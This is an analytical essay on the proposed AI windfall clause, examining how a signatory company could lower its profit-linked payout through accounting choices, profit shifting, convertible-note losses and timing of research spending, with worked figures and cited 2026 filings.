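# How AI companies could avoid a payout tied to their profits as a share of world output

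## The windfall clause and what it means to game it

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large relative to the world economy. The idea comes from a debate about how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect the distribution of wealth. If AI systems come to do most paid work, a few companies could collect a large share of the world's income, and the workers replaced by AI would have no claim to it. Governments could tax that income, but a tax needs a political majority and the money mostly stays in the country that levies it. A windfall clause needs only the company's consent and can benefit people anywhere.

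O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) set out the fullest version of the clause in *The Windfall Clause*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They wrote that they were not very confident companies should adopt it, and they offered their figures as a first attempt. No promise of this kind has yet come due, so working out how a company might avoid one means reading the terms closely and looking at how companies behave under taxes, sale contracts and regulation, where the sums are smaller but the temptation is much the same.

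### Who promises what, and to whom

The company that makes the promise is the signatory. The other party to the contract is the distributor, an organisation that receives the money and either spends it for the common good or passes it on to others who will. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible distributors without choosing among them. They do specify, at least as an illustration, how much the signatory would have to pay.

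A schedule called the windfall function determines how much a signatory pays out for a given year, based on its profit as a share of gross world product (GWP), the sum of all countries' gross domestic product that year. Profit here means the combined pre-tax income of the signatory and the companies it controls, which accountants call consolidated profit.

The clause measures profits as a share of world output rather than in dollars because it might not be triggered for decades, and nobody knows how big the economy will be by then. A profit that would astonish people today could look ordinary in an economy many times larger, and AI is one of the things that might make the economy grow that fast. O'Keefe and colleagues also had a more direct reason. They were worried about one company's weight in the world, which a ratio captures better than a dollar amount does.

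The schedule works like income tax brackets:

| Profit as a share of GWP | Share owed on the profit inside the bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues chose the rates deliberately. A typical company in the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, already gives about 1% of its pre-tax earnings to charity, so the second bracket requires little more than normal corporate giving. The 20% rate is just below the American federal corporate tax rate of 21%. They included the top bracket for completeness, because they find it hard to imagine any company's profits passing 10% of GWP.

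In the paper's worked example, a signatory earns $5 trillion in 2060, in 2010 dollars. Gross world product that year is $268 trillion, according to a forecast by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The signatory owes nothing on the first $268 billion of profit, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit.

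For simplicity, the later arguments use round numbers and assume that GWP is $120 trillion and the signatory's group earns $3 trillion in a year, or 2.5% of GWP. The brackets then change at $120 billion, $1.2 trillion and $12 trillion of profit. The company owes nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% on the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion) and 20% on the last $1.8 trillion ($360 billion). The total is $370.8 billion, or about 12% of its profit, and about 97% of that payout comes from profit above $1.2 trillion.

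When a company's profit P is between 1% and 10% of world product G, it owes 0.2P − 0.00191G. It therefore saves twenty cents for every dollar left out of P and $1.91 billion for every trillion dollars added to the official figure for G.

### How large the thresholds are today

The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026) puts GWP at $118.2 trillion for 2025 and projects $126.3 trillion for 2026, both at market exchange rates. The round $120 trillion lies between the two. On the 2026 projection, a company would need about $126 billion of pre-tax profit before it owed anything, and about $1.26 trillion before the 20% rate applied.

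O'Keefe and colleagues compared their brackets with the most profitable companies of 2018. Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, earned about $111 billion, or 0.129% of that year's GWP, which put it just inside the second bracket. It would have owed about $250 million, which is 1% of the roughly $25 billion it earned above the bracket's lower limit. Elsewhere they write that no existing company was profitable enough to owe anything, which appears to be a mistake. Apple came second with $59.5 billion, a little under 0.07% of GWP, and would have owed nothing. Both figures appear to be profits after tax, while the clause uses profit before tax, so the comparison probably understates both companies' profits as a share of GWP.

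Because the thresholds move with the world economy, a company that repeated Aramco's 2018 profit in 2026 would fall short of the first one. To reach the second, it would need more than eleven times that profit. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the second threshold. A very profitable company of a familiar kind could therefore reach the 1% rate, but the 20% rate, which accounts for nearly all the money, applies only if one company becomes far more profitable than any on record.

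O'Keefe and colleagues considered it an open question whether any serious contender for such profits would sign. The closest arrangement they found among AI developers was OpenAI's "capped-profit" structure at the time, which limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their stake. That cap was not linked to GWP, and the 2026 share pledges are for stock rather than a portion of profits.

### Cheap to sign, expensive to keep

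A company has reason to sign early because the benefits come at once and the cost is remote. It gains public goodwill, an easier time recruiting researchers who care about such things, and perhaps a more sympathetic hearing from governments. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated the cost for a hypothetical company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software companies, those payments would be worth $64.9 billion in 2019. Multiplying by the 1% chance gives an expected cost of $649 million, with all figures in 2010 dollars. That is about one and a half times the $414 million, also in 2010 dollars, given by Gilead Sciences, a drug company and the largest corporate donor of 2015.

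This is a good argument for signing, but a rather worrying one for anybody who hopes to collect. The promise is cheap in 2019 because any payment is decades away and has only a 1% chance of falling due, while signing earns goodwill. If the windfall arrives in 2060, the company owes $488 billion in return for goodwill it earned forty years earlier, and the managers who have to pay may never have met the people who signed. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise half of this problem when they warn that a company with a clear prospect of windfall profits will be less willing to sign. If the same company had signed earlier, it would be just as keen to find a way out.

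In one reported case, a company offered to give away money from a windfall it had already made. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a Belgian mining company in the Congo, made enormous profits from uranium while the United States was building the atomic bomb. In 1946, fearing criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to how much the company had made. This is a weak precedent because the offer was voluntary, the company chose the amount, and no formula tied it to profit.

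O'Keefe and colleagues hope that the 1% bracket will get signatories used to paying. A company whose profits grew slowly towards windfall levels would make small payments for years. The distributor would learn its job while little was at stake, and the payments would be evidence in court that the company meant to be bound. The legal point seems right, but the early payments are weaker evidence of how a company will behave later. With GWP at $120 trillion, a company whose profit stays below 1% of GWP owes at most $10.8 billion a year, on a profit of $1.2 trillion. Paying that without complaint shows only that the company will give up less than 1% of its profit.

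### What a smooth schedule prevents

A badly designed payment schedule can give a company a reason to earn less. Under a cruder rule, for example, a company might owe nothing until its profit passes $1.2 trillion, and then owe 20% of its entire profit. It would keep all of a $1.2 trillion profit, but if it earned $1.3 trillion it would pay $260 billion and keep only $1.04 trillion. It would have to earn $1.5 trillion to keep $1.2 trillion again. Anywhere between $1.2 trillion and $1.5 trillion, shareholders would be better off if managers wasted enough money to bring profit back down to $1.2 trillion, for instance on buildings and machines the company does not need.

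O'Keefe and colleagues set out to avoid this. One of their six design aims, which they call incentive alignment, is that a signatory should always be better off with more profit. The brackets achieve this because a company that earns one more dollar above the 1% line owes only twenty cents of it. The total owed also rises without sudden steps, which they say makes it harder for a signatory to decide when to start evading.

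The first claim is correct but narrower than it might seem. The brackets make it foolish for a company to give up a dollar of profit to save twenty cents, but they don't discourage it from keeping the dollar and moving it out of the measured profits. A company considering this would look at the marginal rate (the rate on the next dollar), which does jump from 1% to 20%.

Suppose it costs five cents, in lawyers' fees and inconvenience, to take a dollar out of measured profit while the owners keep the use of it. Below $1.2 trillion, nobody would bother, because the company would owe only one cent on that dollar. Above that line, the company would save twenty cents. In the running example, the company has $1.8 trillion above the line, so if the cost per dollar held at that scale, it could come out $270 billion ahead. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge the jump in the marginal rate and reply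 that the totals on either side of it hardly differ. That is true, and it addresses the concern that a company might earn less, but not the concern that it might report less, since the company would know exactly when underreporting becomes worthwhile.

### From value to payout

The good that an AI system does goes through several conversions before it becomes money for a distributor, and value can be lost at each one. Suppose the systems of the company in the running example are worth $9 trillion a year to the people and businesses that use them, and the users pay $5 trillion. The users keep the other $4 trillion as what economists call consumer surplus, the difference between what a good is worth to its user and what the user pays. A clause based on profit does not count this surplus.

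Such a clause also doesn't cover what the people who run the company gain from its systems without selling anything. They might be able to use the best model for a year before anyone else can, or have easier access to government ministers. Economists call gains like these, which other shareholders do not share, private benefits of control. They can be worth a great deal without ever appearing as revenue.

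Of the $5 trillion that users pay, $2 trillion goes on wages, chips, electricity and anything else the accounts treat as a cost. That leaves $3 trillion of profit, provided that the costs are real and recorded in the right year. The formula counts this profit only if it appears in the accounts of the signatory or of a company whose results the signatory reports with its own. The last step is to divide the profit by GWP, which gives 2.5%. The signatory then owes $370.8 billion, about 4% of the $9 trillion at the start of the chain.

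The public can still benefit from the other 96%. Most of the $4 trillion of consumer surplus may already serve the clause's purpose if there are many users and some of them are poor. Wages also provide people with income. A low payout by itself is therefore weak evidence of gaming, and judging whether a company gamed the clause requires knowing why the payout was low.

### Four reasons why little or nothing arrives

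A company can simply refuse to pay. If its accounts show $3 trillion in profit and it withholds the $370.8 billion the distributor asks for, it has plainly breached the contract, however hard the contract may be to enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a variant in which the company pays its profits out to shareholders as dividends before the distributor can collect. The company still has the same profit on paper and owes the same amount, so this is also a failure to pay a debt. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a company may lawfully pay dividends only out of what remains after its liabilities, but this protection fails if the clause was never legally binding.

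A company avoids the payout when it arranges its affairs so that it owes less but keeps the gains, without openly breaking its word. For example, a company with $3 trillion in profit could arrange for $1 trillion of it to arise in another company that has the same shareholders but isn't covered by the clause. Its reported profit would fall to $2 trillion, and its payout would fall by $200 billion to $170.8 billion. The shareholders' two companies would still make $3 trillion between them.

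Now take a company that cuts its prices. Its customers pay $1 trillion less for the same services, and again reported profit falls to $2 trillion and the payout to $170.8 billion. The distributor cannot tell the two companies apart by looking at the reported profit or at the cheque. The shareholders can, as these figures (in billions of dollars, before tax) make plain:

| | Reported profit | Payout | Left for the shareholders |
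|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 3,000 | 370.8 | 2,629.2 |
| $1 trillion moves to a company outside the clause | 2,000 | 170.8 | 2,829.2 |
| Prices fall by $1 trillion | 2,000 | 170.8 | 1,829.2 |

The price cut reduces profits by $1 trillion and the payout by $200 billion, so shareholders lose $800 billion. Nobody would give up $1 trillion just to save $200 billion, so the company must have had another reason, and the lower payout is a side effect of an honest business choice. The difference between this and avoidance is who ends up with the $1 trillion. If customers have it, the public has benefited in another way, but if the owners or managers still have it, or can get it back when they like, the clause has failed.

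Companies can also owe little or nothing without cheating if AI profits are spread among them. Suppose AI brings in the same $3 trillion of profit, but ten rival companies, all signatories, earn $300 billion each. Each owes 1% of the $180 billion it earned above $120 billion, which is $1.8 billion. Together they pay $18 billion, where a single company would have paid $370.8 billion. If competition pushed each company's profit below $120 billion, they would pay nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote the clause for extreme concentration of profit in one company, and they say that other situations call for other measures. But someone who expected the clause to share out the gains from AI in general would be disappointed, and might well suspect a trick.

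Real cases will be harder to classify. A company may cut its prices to drive out rivals, planning to raise them later and recover part of the trillion its customers saved. Ten rivals may have the same few owners. A company may spend $1 trillion on data centres because it expects to earn more, because it wants to report less profit that year, or for both reasons, and its own managers might not be able to say how much each reason mattered. Tracing where the money goes seems better than guessing at motives, although a court may have to do some of both.

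O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) anticipated part of this problem in a shorter paper, also called *The Windfall Clause*. They distinguished legal ways of getting round the promise, such as contract loopholes and strategic accounting, from deliberately flouting it. They thought that careful drafting could deal with some of the problem, but that the clause probably could not cope with deliberate flouting on its own. In the 2020 report, O'Keefe and colleagues discuss particular routes in more detail. They argue that the clause can cover the whole group if profits might move to subsidiaries, and that if the signatory sold its AI to an outsider, the sale price would itself count as profit. They concede that other ways round "probably remain", and expect that drafting and testing better clauses will take much more work.

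## What counts as profit

The payout is calculated from the signatory's pre-tax income, which is its revenue for the year minus its costs, before income tax. In an endnote, O'Keefe and colleagues say that signatories' accounting methods will need further discussion, especially to avoid penalising prudent reinvestment, but that this simple definition is enough for an introductory report. That seems fair, and large companies already produce the figure and pay auditors to check it. But hardly any of the figures used to calculate pre-tax income are plain counts of money. A company records revenue when it judges that it has earned it, and a cost when it judges that it has used something up. Both judgements depend on managers' estimates.

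### Down the income statement

The company in the running example makes $3 trillion of profit on $5 trillion of revenue. That is so far above the 1% line that every $100 billion its managers can take out of the year's profit saves the company $20 billion.

AI companies could first lower their reported profit by recording revenue later. Many customers pay in advance, and the company records the revenue as it provides the service. If a contract covers the use of a model this year and upgrades and support next year, the company has to decide how much of the price to assign to each year, often without a separate market price to check against. Assigning an extra 6% of this year's sales to next year's service would reduce this year's profit by $300 billion.

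A company can also delay profit by writing off its equipment faster. It spreads the cost of a long-lived asset over the years it expects to use it, so each year's cost depends on a guess about how long the asset will last. Suppose the company has just bought $1.5 trillion of chips and buildings. Spread over five years, the cost is $300 billion a year, and over three years it is $500 billion a year. Choosing three years instead of five lowers profit by $200 billion, and the payout by $40 billion, in each of the first three years. Profit is then $300 billion higher in each of the fourth and fifth years, because there is no cost left to charge. An outsider would struggle to prove that three years was the wrong guess, because AI chips really might be obsolete by then.

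Managers can also charge a loss before it happens. They can write down old data centres they think have lost value, or make a provision, which is a charge for a cost they expect but have not yet paid, such as damages in a lawsuit. An AI company would have a better excuse for provisions than most companies. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports a warning by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that a severe enough AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. Accounting rules don't allow a provision for every possible disaster, but nobody knows what a sensible provision for that kind of risk would be. If the claims never arrive, the company has to release the provision, which adds the amount back to its profit, possibly in a year when the clause requires the company to pay out much less of it.

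Shares given to employees also count as a cost, although no cash leaves the company, and this charge never comes back as later profit. The cost is usually real, because existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company. According to Franzen's figures, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, but an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion excluding share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. Those two items came to about $2.3 billion, or 14% of revenue. The same proportion in the running example would be $710 billion, though a mature company would probably pay out a smaller proportion. Whether this counts as avoidance depends on who receives the shares. If the founders own most of the company and also receive most of the awards, they are mostly transferring value to themselves, yet the company still records a cost.

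### Moving $300 billion into another year

Most of the other choices affect only when profit is counted. Over a company's whole life, each sale and each cost enters the accounts once, so a dollar of profit moved out of one year is counted in another. The company's gain from moving it depends on the rate it faces in that other year.

Suppose the managers move $300 billion of profit out of a year in which the company earns $3 trillion. Reported profit falls to $2.7 trillion, which is still above the 1% line, and the payout falls by 20% of $300 billion, or $60 billion. The table shows what happens if the $300 billion returns to reported profit the following year and GWP has not changed.

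| Next year's profit without the shift | Extra payout when the $300 billion returns | Permanent saving |
|---|---|---|
| $3 trillion | $60 billion | Nothing |
| $1.1 trillion | $41 billion | $19 billion |
| $800 billion | $3 billion | $57 billion |

In the first row the company only postpones its payment, but at the 10% discount rate that O'Keefe and colleagues use elsewhere, paying $60 billion one year late still gains it about $5.5 billion. In the last row the delayed profit later falls in the 1% bracket, and the distributor permanently loses nearly all of the payment. A company that expects its windfall to be brief, perhaps because rivals are catching up, therefore has a much stronger reason to delay than one that expects to dominate for decades.

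A company can also stay in the first row and keep deferring payment. If it moves $300 billion forward every year, the amount leaving each year cancels the amount arriving, and the $60 billion it saved in the first year stays unpaid for as long as it continues. This is in effect an interest-free loan from the distributor. If the company grows and moves a larger sum forward each year, the loan grows too.

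A company can save even more by smoothing its profits across years. The function applies to each year separately, so the company owes little or nothing on its first $1.2 trillion of profit every year. A company that earns $3 trillion in one year and nothing in the next owes $370.8 billion. If it can report $1.5 trillion in each year instead, it owes $70.8 billion each time, or $141.6 billion in all. Basing the payout on average profit over several years would remove the reward for smoothing, but only by giving every company with uneven profits the lower bill. The drafters would have to raise the rates or lower the thresholds to recover the lost money.

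### Dividends, interest and the payout itself

Paying dividends does not lower the profit figure, because dividends are paid out of profit the company has already counted. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on the legal rule that a company must allow for its liabilities before it pays dividends. This rule protects the distributor once the year is over and the amount owed is known. It is less useful during the year, when a company may pay quarterly dividends before anyone knows its annual profit, let alone GWP. A clause could require the signatory to set money aside through the year, much as people pay estimated tax.

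Interest threatens the payout more than dividends do, because a company subtracts interest when it calculates pre-tax income. Suppose the shareholders exchange $2 trillion of their shares for loans to the company at 10% interest. They now receive $200 billion a year as lenders that they might otherwise have received as owners. Reported profit is $200 billion lower each year and the payout $40 billion lower, and neither reduction is reversed later. O'Keefe and colleagues' definition adds back income taxes but not interest. A more careful definition would add back at least the interest paid to owners.

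A windfall payout could also reduce the profit used to calculate it, because donations count as costs. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's expenses in the third quarter of 2026 included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. Without those charges, its operating loss of $567 million would have been an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. If a signatory deducted its windfall payout in the same way, the payout in the running example would be $309 billion, which is $61.8 billion less than the distributor would receive if the payout were not deducted. This gap, at least, is easy to close by defining profit in the clause as profit before any payment under the clause.

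### An $80 billion loss at a growing company

A company's reported profit can also miss a large gain that nobody is trying to hide. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company publishes before it first sells shares to the public. The filing reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, calls this one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Over the same six months, the company's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used.

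Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $10 billion this way and the company's value then doubles. The shares the investor could claim are now worth $20 billion, so the company owes something worth $20 billion. The extra $10 billion appears as a loss in accounts like Anthropic's, even though no money has moved. Franzen reports that revaluing notes and other financing instruments produced $72.4 billion of Anthropic's loss, and that non-cash charges on further instruments added $8.72 billion. Together these slightly exceed the net loss.

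The company was reporting a loss because investors thought it was worth much more than before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, flatly calls it profitable and argues that the notes had in effect already become shares. That may be slightly too strong, since the company also had a small operating loss and attributed the improvement in its cash flow partly to when customers paid and when it paid its suppliers. Companies can also manipulate cash flow by changing the timing of payments. But stock-market investors evidently agreed that the $80.7 billion mattered little. The company was worth $1.5 trillion when it priced its shares in November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). By then it had also reported a third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*,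 also attributes mostly to the notes.

Anthropic would have owed nothing under any windfall clause in 2026, because even its operating result was close to zero. The effect would matter for a much larger company. Suppose the company in the running example had issued notes that entitle lenders to a tenth of its shares, and its value rose by $18 trillion during the year. It would record a loss of about $1.8 trillion on the notes. That would cancel all its profit above the 1% line and cut the payout from $370.8 billion to $10.8 billion. Such a loss could plausibly coincide with windfall profits, because investors are likely to value an AI company much more highly in the year it first earns them. If the company's value fell instead, it would record a gain on the notes and could owe a larger payout.

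OpenAI is another example. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a post on the blog capefearadvisors, gives OpenAI's operating loss as $20.92 billion and its net loss as $60.4 billion, and attributes the roughly $40 billion difference to the same kind of revaluation. The problem should fade once a company's investors hold ordinary shares, because a company does not record a loss when its own share price rises. However, a company that wanted to keep its reported profit low could issue more notes.

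Using operating income, which leaves out gains and losses on financial instruments, would avoid all this, but it would also leave out some gains that the clause is supposed to catch. Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic, recorded upward adjustments of about $50.5 billion on its Anthropic stock in the second quarter of 2026, according to a passage from Amazon's accounts in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The rise in value that produced a loss for Anthropic was a gain for Amazon. Under a clause based on operating income, a signatory that held large stakes in successful AI companies but sold little itself would owe almost nothing. It would probably be better to leave out only changes in the value of claims on the signatory's own shares.

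### How companies have responded to charges on reported profit

The closest evidence on what managers actually do, rather than what they could do, comes from American taxes. The United States normally taxes companies on a profit figure calculated under tax law, which is often well below the profit they report to shareholders. From 1987 to 1989 it also taxed the difference at about 10%, as part of the alternative minimum tax. Reporting a dollar less profit could therefore save a company about ten cents, half of what it would save under the clause's 20% rate.

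Some early studies found that companies responded to the charge by changing the profits they reported. Gramlich's 1991 study looked at accruals, the accounting entries that separate reported profit from cash. Companies chose accruals that lowered their profits in 1987, the first year of the charge, and the evidence generally supported the idea that they had raised them in 1986, as one would expect if managers were moving profit out of the years when the charge applied. Dhaliwal and Wang, in *The effect of book income adjustment in the 1986 alternative minimum tax*, compared companies whose effective tax rate in 1986 was below 23%, and which were therefore more exposed to the charge, with companies above that rate. They found that the more exposed companies shifted items between years to reduce what they owed.

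Dhaliwal and Wang's estimates, once rescaled, imply that a company reports about 1.7% less profit when it keeps 1% less of each extra dollar. Under the windfall clause, a company that crosses the 1% line keeps 80 cents of the next dollar instead of 99. If it responded as strongly as the estimates imply, its reported profit would fall by around 30%. Nobody has tested such a response at close to this scale, and there are good reasons to doubt the original estimates.

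The problem is how researchers pick the companies exposed to the charge. A company's tax rate looks low in a year when its reported profit is unusually high compared with its taxable income. That gap will tend to shrink the next year whatever the law says, because unusual years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The shrinkage looks like avoidance, and once researchers allow for it, companies' response to the charge may be close to zero. Choi, Gramlich and Thomas (2001), in *Potential Errors in Detecting Earnings Management*, re-examined five of the early papers for errors of method. American Action Forum's *Before the BBB There Was the BURP*, by a think tank opposed to such taxes, concludes that the experiment made financial reporting worse, but the evidence does not seem strong enough to support that conclusion.

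Congress tried again in 2022 with a minimum tax of 15% on the reported profit of large corporations, starting with the 2023 tax year. While the bill was still before Congress, Legal Dive expected finance teams to defer income and reduce unrealised gains where they could. Investors still seem to have expected the tax to cost the targeted companies money. *Investor Perceptions of the Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax* found that these companies had significantly lower share returns than others around the main steps in the bill's passage. But those returns reflect what investors expected before the tax began, and they don't measure how much profit the companies would manage to hide.

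The corporate alternative minimum tax (CAMT) seems to have changed little so far. Bloomberg Government's *The New CAMT Does Not Meaningfully Alter Corporate Tax Outcomes* (2026) reaches this conclusion in a preliminary evaluation. The design of the tax may explain the result. In *The 15% Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax*, Gravelle (2023) points out that Congress made several adjustments to reported profits, including allowances for the faster write-offs in tax law and for losses from other years. These brought the figure closer to the taxable income it was meant to check. A company can therefore owe little under such rules without manipulating its reported profits.

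That precedent is worrying for the windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues want accounting rules that allow for prudent reinvestment, and signatories will make other reasonable requests when they negotiate the definition of profit. Each exception may be sensible on its own, but together they could leave very little to share.

### What limits the manipulation

A company cannot report any profit it likes, because an auditor has to approve the accounts and securities regulators can punish a company that misleads its investors. Legal Dive warned in 2022 that attempts to lower reported earnings might attract questions from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator. These checks work better against invented figures than against managers who pick the low end of a range that an honest accountant could defend. At windfall scale, such a range could be very wide. If the auditor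 would accept any profit between $2.7 trillion and $3 trillion, reporting the lowest figure instead of the highest would be worth $60 billion to the company.

Auditors also differ in how much discretion they allow their clients. *Auditors Influence On Earnings Management* studied 72 American life insurers from 1984 to 1989, a period that includes the charge on reported profit. How far the insurers used accounting choices to lower their profits varied significantly with which of the eight big audit firms they employed, and the auditors with the largest market share appeared to allow great discretion. Life insurance may be unusually flexible because it involves long-range estimates, but a company estimating the lifespan of AI chips or the cost of a future AI accident would be in a similar position. The distributor would be wise to ask for the right to appoint its own accountant.

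The strongest restraint ought to be the managers' wish to look successful. Suppose investors value a company at twenty times its profit. If they took a $300 billion fall in profit at face value, the company would lose $6 trillion of market value to save $60 billion, and no sensible manager would accept that. For most companies in most years, this incentive is probably a better safeguard than any legal clause.

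But it works only if investors believe the lower figure, and Anthropic's listing suggests that they need not. The company reported a huge loss under standard accounting rules alongside an adjusted profit, and investors valued it at $1.5 trillion. A signatory could deliberately do the same, using truthful footnotes to tell shareholders that the business was doing far better than its pre-tax income suggested. The distributor could read those footnotes too, but under O'Keefe and colleagues' definition they would not increase the payout. A clause requiring the signatory to explain every difference between the profit it advertises to investors and the profit it reports to the distributor would at least force managers to defend both numbers in public.

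## When reinvestment postpones a payout and when it avoids one

Spending profit can lower the payout by much more than choosing when to record it, but it costs the company real money, while changing the timing costs almost nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues mention that a signatory might hold its profit down through unnecessary capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines. This would reduce profit slowly, because companies spread the cost of such assets over several years.

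By contrast, companies expense most research costs, meaning they charge them against profit in full in the year they incur them, because nobody can be sure the research will produce anything of lasting value. An AI company could therefore cut its payout much faster by hiring researchers than by building data centres.

Suppose the company in the running example spends an extra $1 trillion in a year. If it spends the money on research, its profit falls from $3 trillion to $2 trillion and its payout falls from $370.8 billion to $170.8 billion. If it buys equipment and writes it off evenly over five years, its profit falls by only $200 billion in the first year, and it still owes $330.8 billion. The write-offs cut the payout by another $40 billion in each of the next four years. Both kinds of spending save a total of $200 billion, provided the 20% rate applies throughout, but most of the saving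 on equipment comes later. At a discount rate of 10%, the five savings on equipment are worth about $167 billion today.

Computing can fall on either side of this line. A company that buys chips spreads the cost over several years, while one that rents them on a short contract records the rent as an expense as it goes. A signatory that wanted a low profit this year could therefore rent. Rijo's article on Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 links the operating loss to $5 billion of short-term compute. If Anthropic had bought chips instead, much of the cost would have appeared in its accounts later.

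The tax meaning of "expensing" often causes confusion. *Full expensing and the corporation tax base* (Adam and Miller, 2023) describes a British policy that lets companies deduct the whole cost of qualifying plant and machinery from their taxable profit at once. The deduction lowers taxable profit but not reported profit, which the windfall clause uses, so a signatory would get no such relief unless it negotiated one. Evidence from taxes therefore tends to overstate how much a signatory could save by buying equipment.

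### The distributor as a silent partner

When the company spends its profit on research, the distributor receives less now but may receive more later, because successful research raises future profit and the distributor gets a share of it. Under fairly strict conditions, the later gain exactly offsets the loss.

Suppose the company spends an amount I on research this year, expenses all of it, and gets back R next year. The marginal rate is t in both years and the discount rate is r. The payout falls by tI this year and rises by tR next year, so its present value changes by

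t × (R/(1 + r) − I)

The part in brackets is the project's value to somebody who owes no payout, which is its returns in today's money minus its cost. The distributor gains or loses the fraction t of that value. If the research earns exactly the discount rate, the bracket is zero and the distributor loses nothing by waiting. Devereux's *Issues in the Design of Taxes on Corporate Profit* (2012) gives the same result for a tax on a company's cash flows, also known as a Brown tax. Australia proposed a variant of this tax for resource companies in 2010, according to the Centre for Independent Studies' *The Unworkable Solution*, which criticizes the idea.

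With a 20% rate and a 10% discount rate, $1 trillion of research has these effects (in billions of dollars):

| Return next year | Payout lost this year | Extra payout next year | Value of that today | Net change for the distributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,320 | 200 | 264 | 240 | +40 |
| 1,100 | 200 | 220 | 200 | 0 |
| 550 | 200 | 110 | 100 | −100 |
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | −200 |

The distributor is like a silent partner who puts up a fifth of the money and takes a fifth of the proceeds but has no say in how the business is run. The shareholders put up the other four-fifths, so if the research returns nothing, they lose $800 billion, as they would from a $1 trillion price cut. Devereux points out that a project worth doing before such a tax is still worth doing after it, as long as the rate is below 100%. By the same arithmetic, a project that loses money before the tax still loses money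 after it. So a company has no reason to waste money unless the rate changes or somebody other than the shareholders benefits.

Equipment doesn't quite fit this result, even at a constant rate, because the company has to wait for its deductions. Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon (2022), in *Excess Profit Taxes*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, derive the effect of an ordinary profit tax when shareholders provide the money. The tax raises the return a project needs to break even, after depreciation, from r to r/(1 − t). With the same rates as before, the required return rises from 10% to 12.5%, so a data centre that earned 11% would be worth building only without the clause. On this reckoning, a signatory above the 1% line would buy too little equipment, the opposite of what O'Keefe and colleagues feared.

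The clause would also favor research over equipment. Devereux gives the example of a business choosing between a high-tech method that needs research and a low-tech one that doesn't, and notes that the choice may depend on how generously the tax system treats each kind of spending. Here the research saves $200 billion in today's money and the equipment saves $167 billion, so a company that was otherwise indifferent would choose the research.

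### Deducting at 20% and paying at 1%

The silent-partner result holds only if the same rate applies in the year of the research and the year of the returns, and a clause with brackets can't guarantee that. If the company does its research while it is above the 1% line and collects the returns after it has dropped below, the distributor pays for a fifth of the research but gets a hundredth of the returns.

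Hebous and colleagues show how this can lead a company to fund a loss-making project, which economists call gold-plating. In their example, a company earns an excess profit of 100 in each of two periods and can spend 100 on a project that returns only 90, with all amounts in present values. It declines if there is no extra tax, or if a 20% tax applies in both periods. But if the tax applies only in the first period, the spending cuts the company's tax bill by 20 and the returns are untaxed. Shareholders gain 10 and the tax collector loses 20, for a net loss of 10.

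The windfall clause would work in nearly the same way, except that its 20% rate falls to 1% rather than to zero. Shareholders pay 80 cents of each dollar of research and later keep 99 cents of each dollar it returns, so they break even on research that returns only 81 cents on the dollar. Suppose the company spends $1 trillion on research that returns $850 billion, all in years when its profit is below 1% of world output. Shareholders gain $41.5 billion and the distributor loses $191.5 billion. This could happen to any company whose windfall is brief, or whose profit lasts but grows more slowly than world output, so that the threshold rises above it.

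It is much harder to avoid a payout by reinvesting in equipment. A company deducts the cost of a data centre over roughly the same years that the data centre earns money, so the payout rate is usually similar for the deductions and the returns. Slow depreciation therefore protects the distributor fairly well, though it is inconvenient for the company.

The brackets have the reverse effect on a company that is still growing. Below the 1% line, a dollar spent on research reduces its payout by one cent. If the research succeeds and lifts the company over the line, the company keeps only 80 cents of each extra dollar of profit. To be worth doing, the research would have to return about $1.24 in present value for each dollar spent. O'Keefe and colleagues respond to the general worry about innovation by arguing that windfall profits are so unlikely that they make up very little of a company's expected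 value. That argument is weaker for a company about to cross the line, because its chance of windfall profits is much higher.

Such a company could also complain that the clause is unfair. Magalhães and De Lillo, in *The Return of Windfall Taxation*, distinguish the profit an oil company earns by taking the risk of finding a new deposit from the extra profit it gets when the oil price jumps. Only the extra profit from the price jump is a windfall in the strict sense. Much of an AI company's profit would look more like the reward for finding a deposit, and the company would have paid for nearly all of the research itself. Its negotiators could reasonably ask to deduct some of that earlier spending from later profits. If the distributor agreed, the definition of profit would have one more exception.

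### Spending that other people help to pay for

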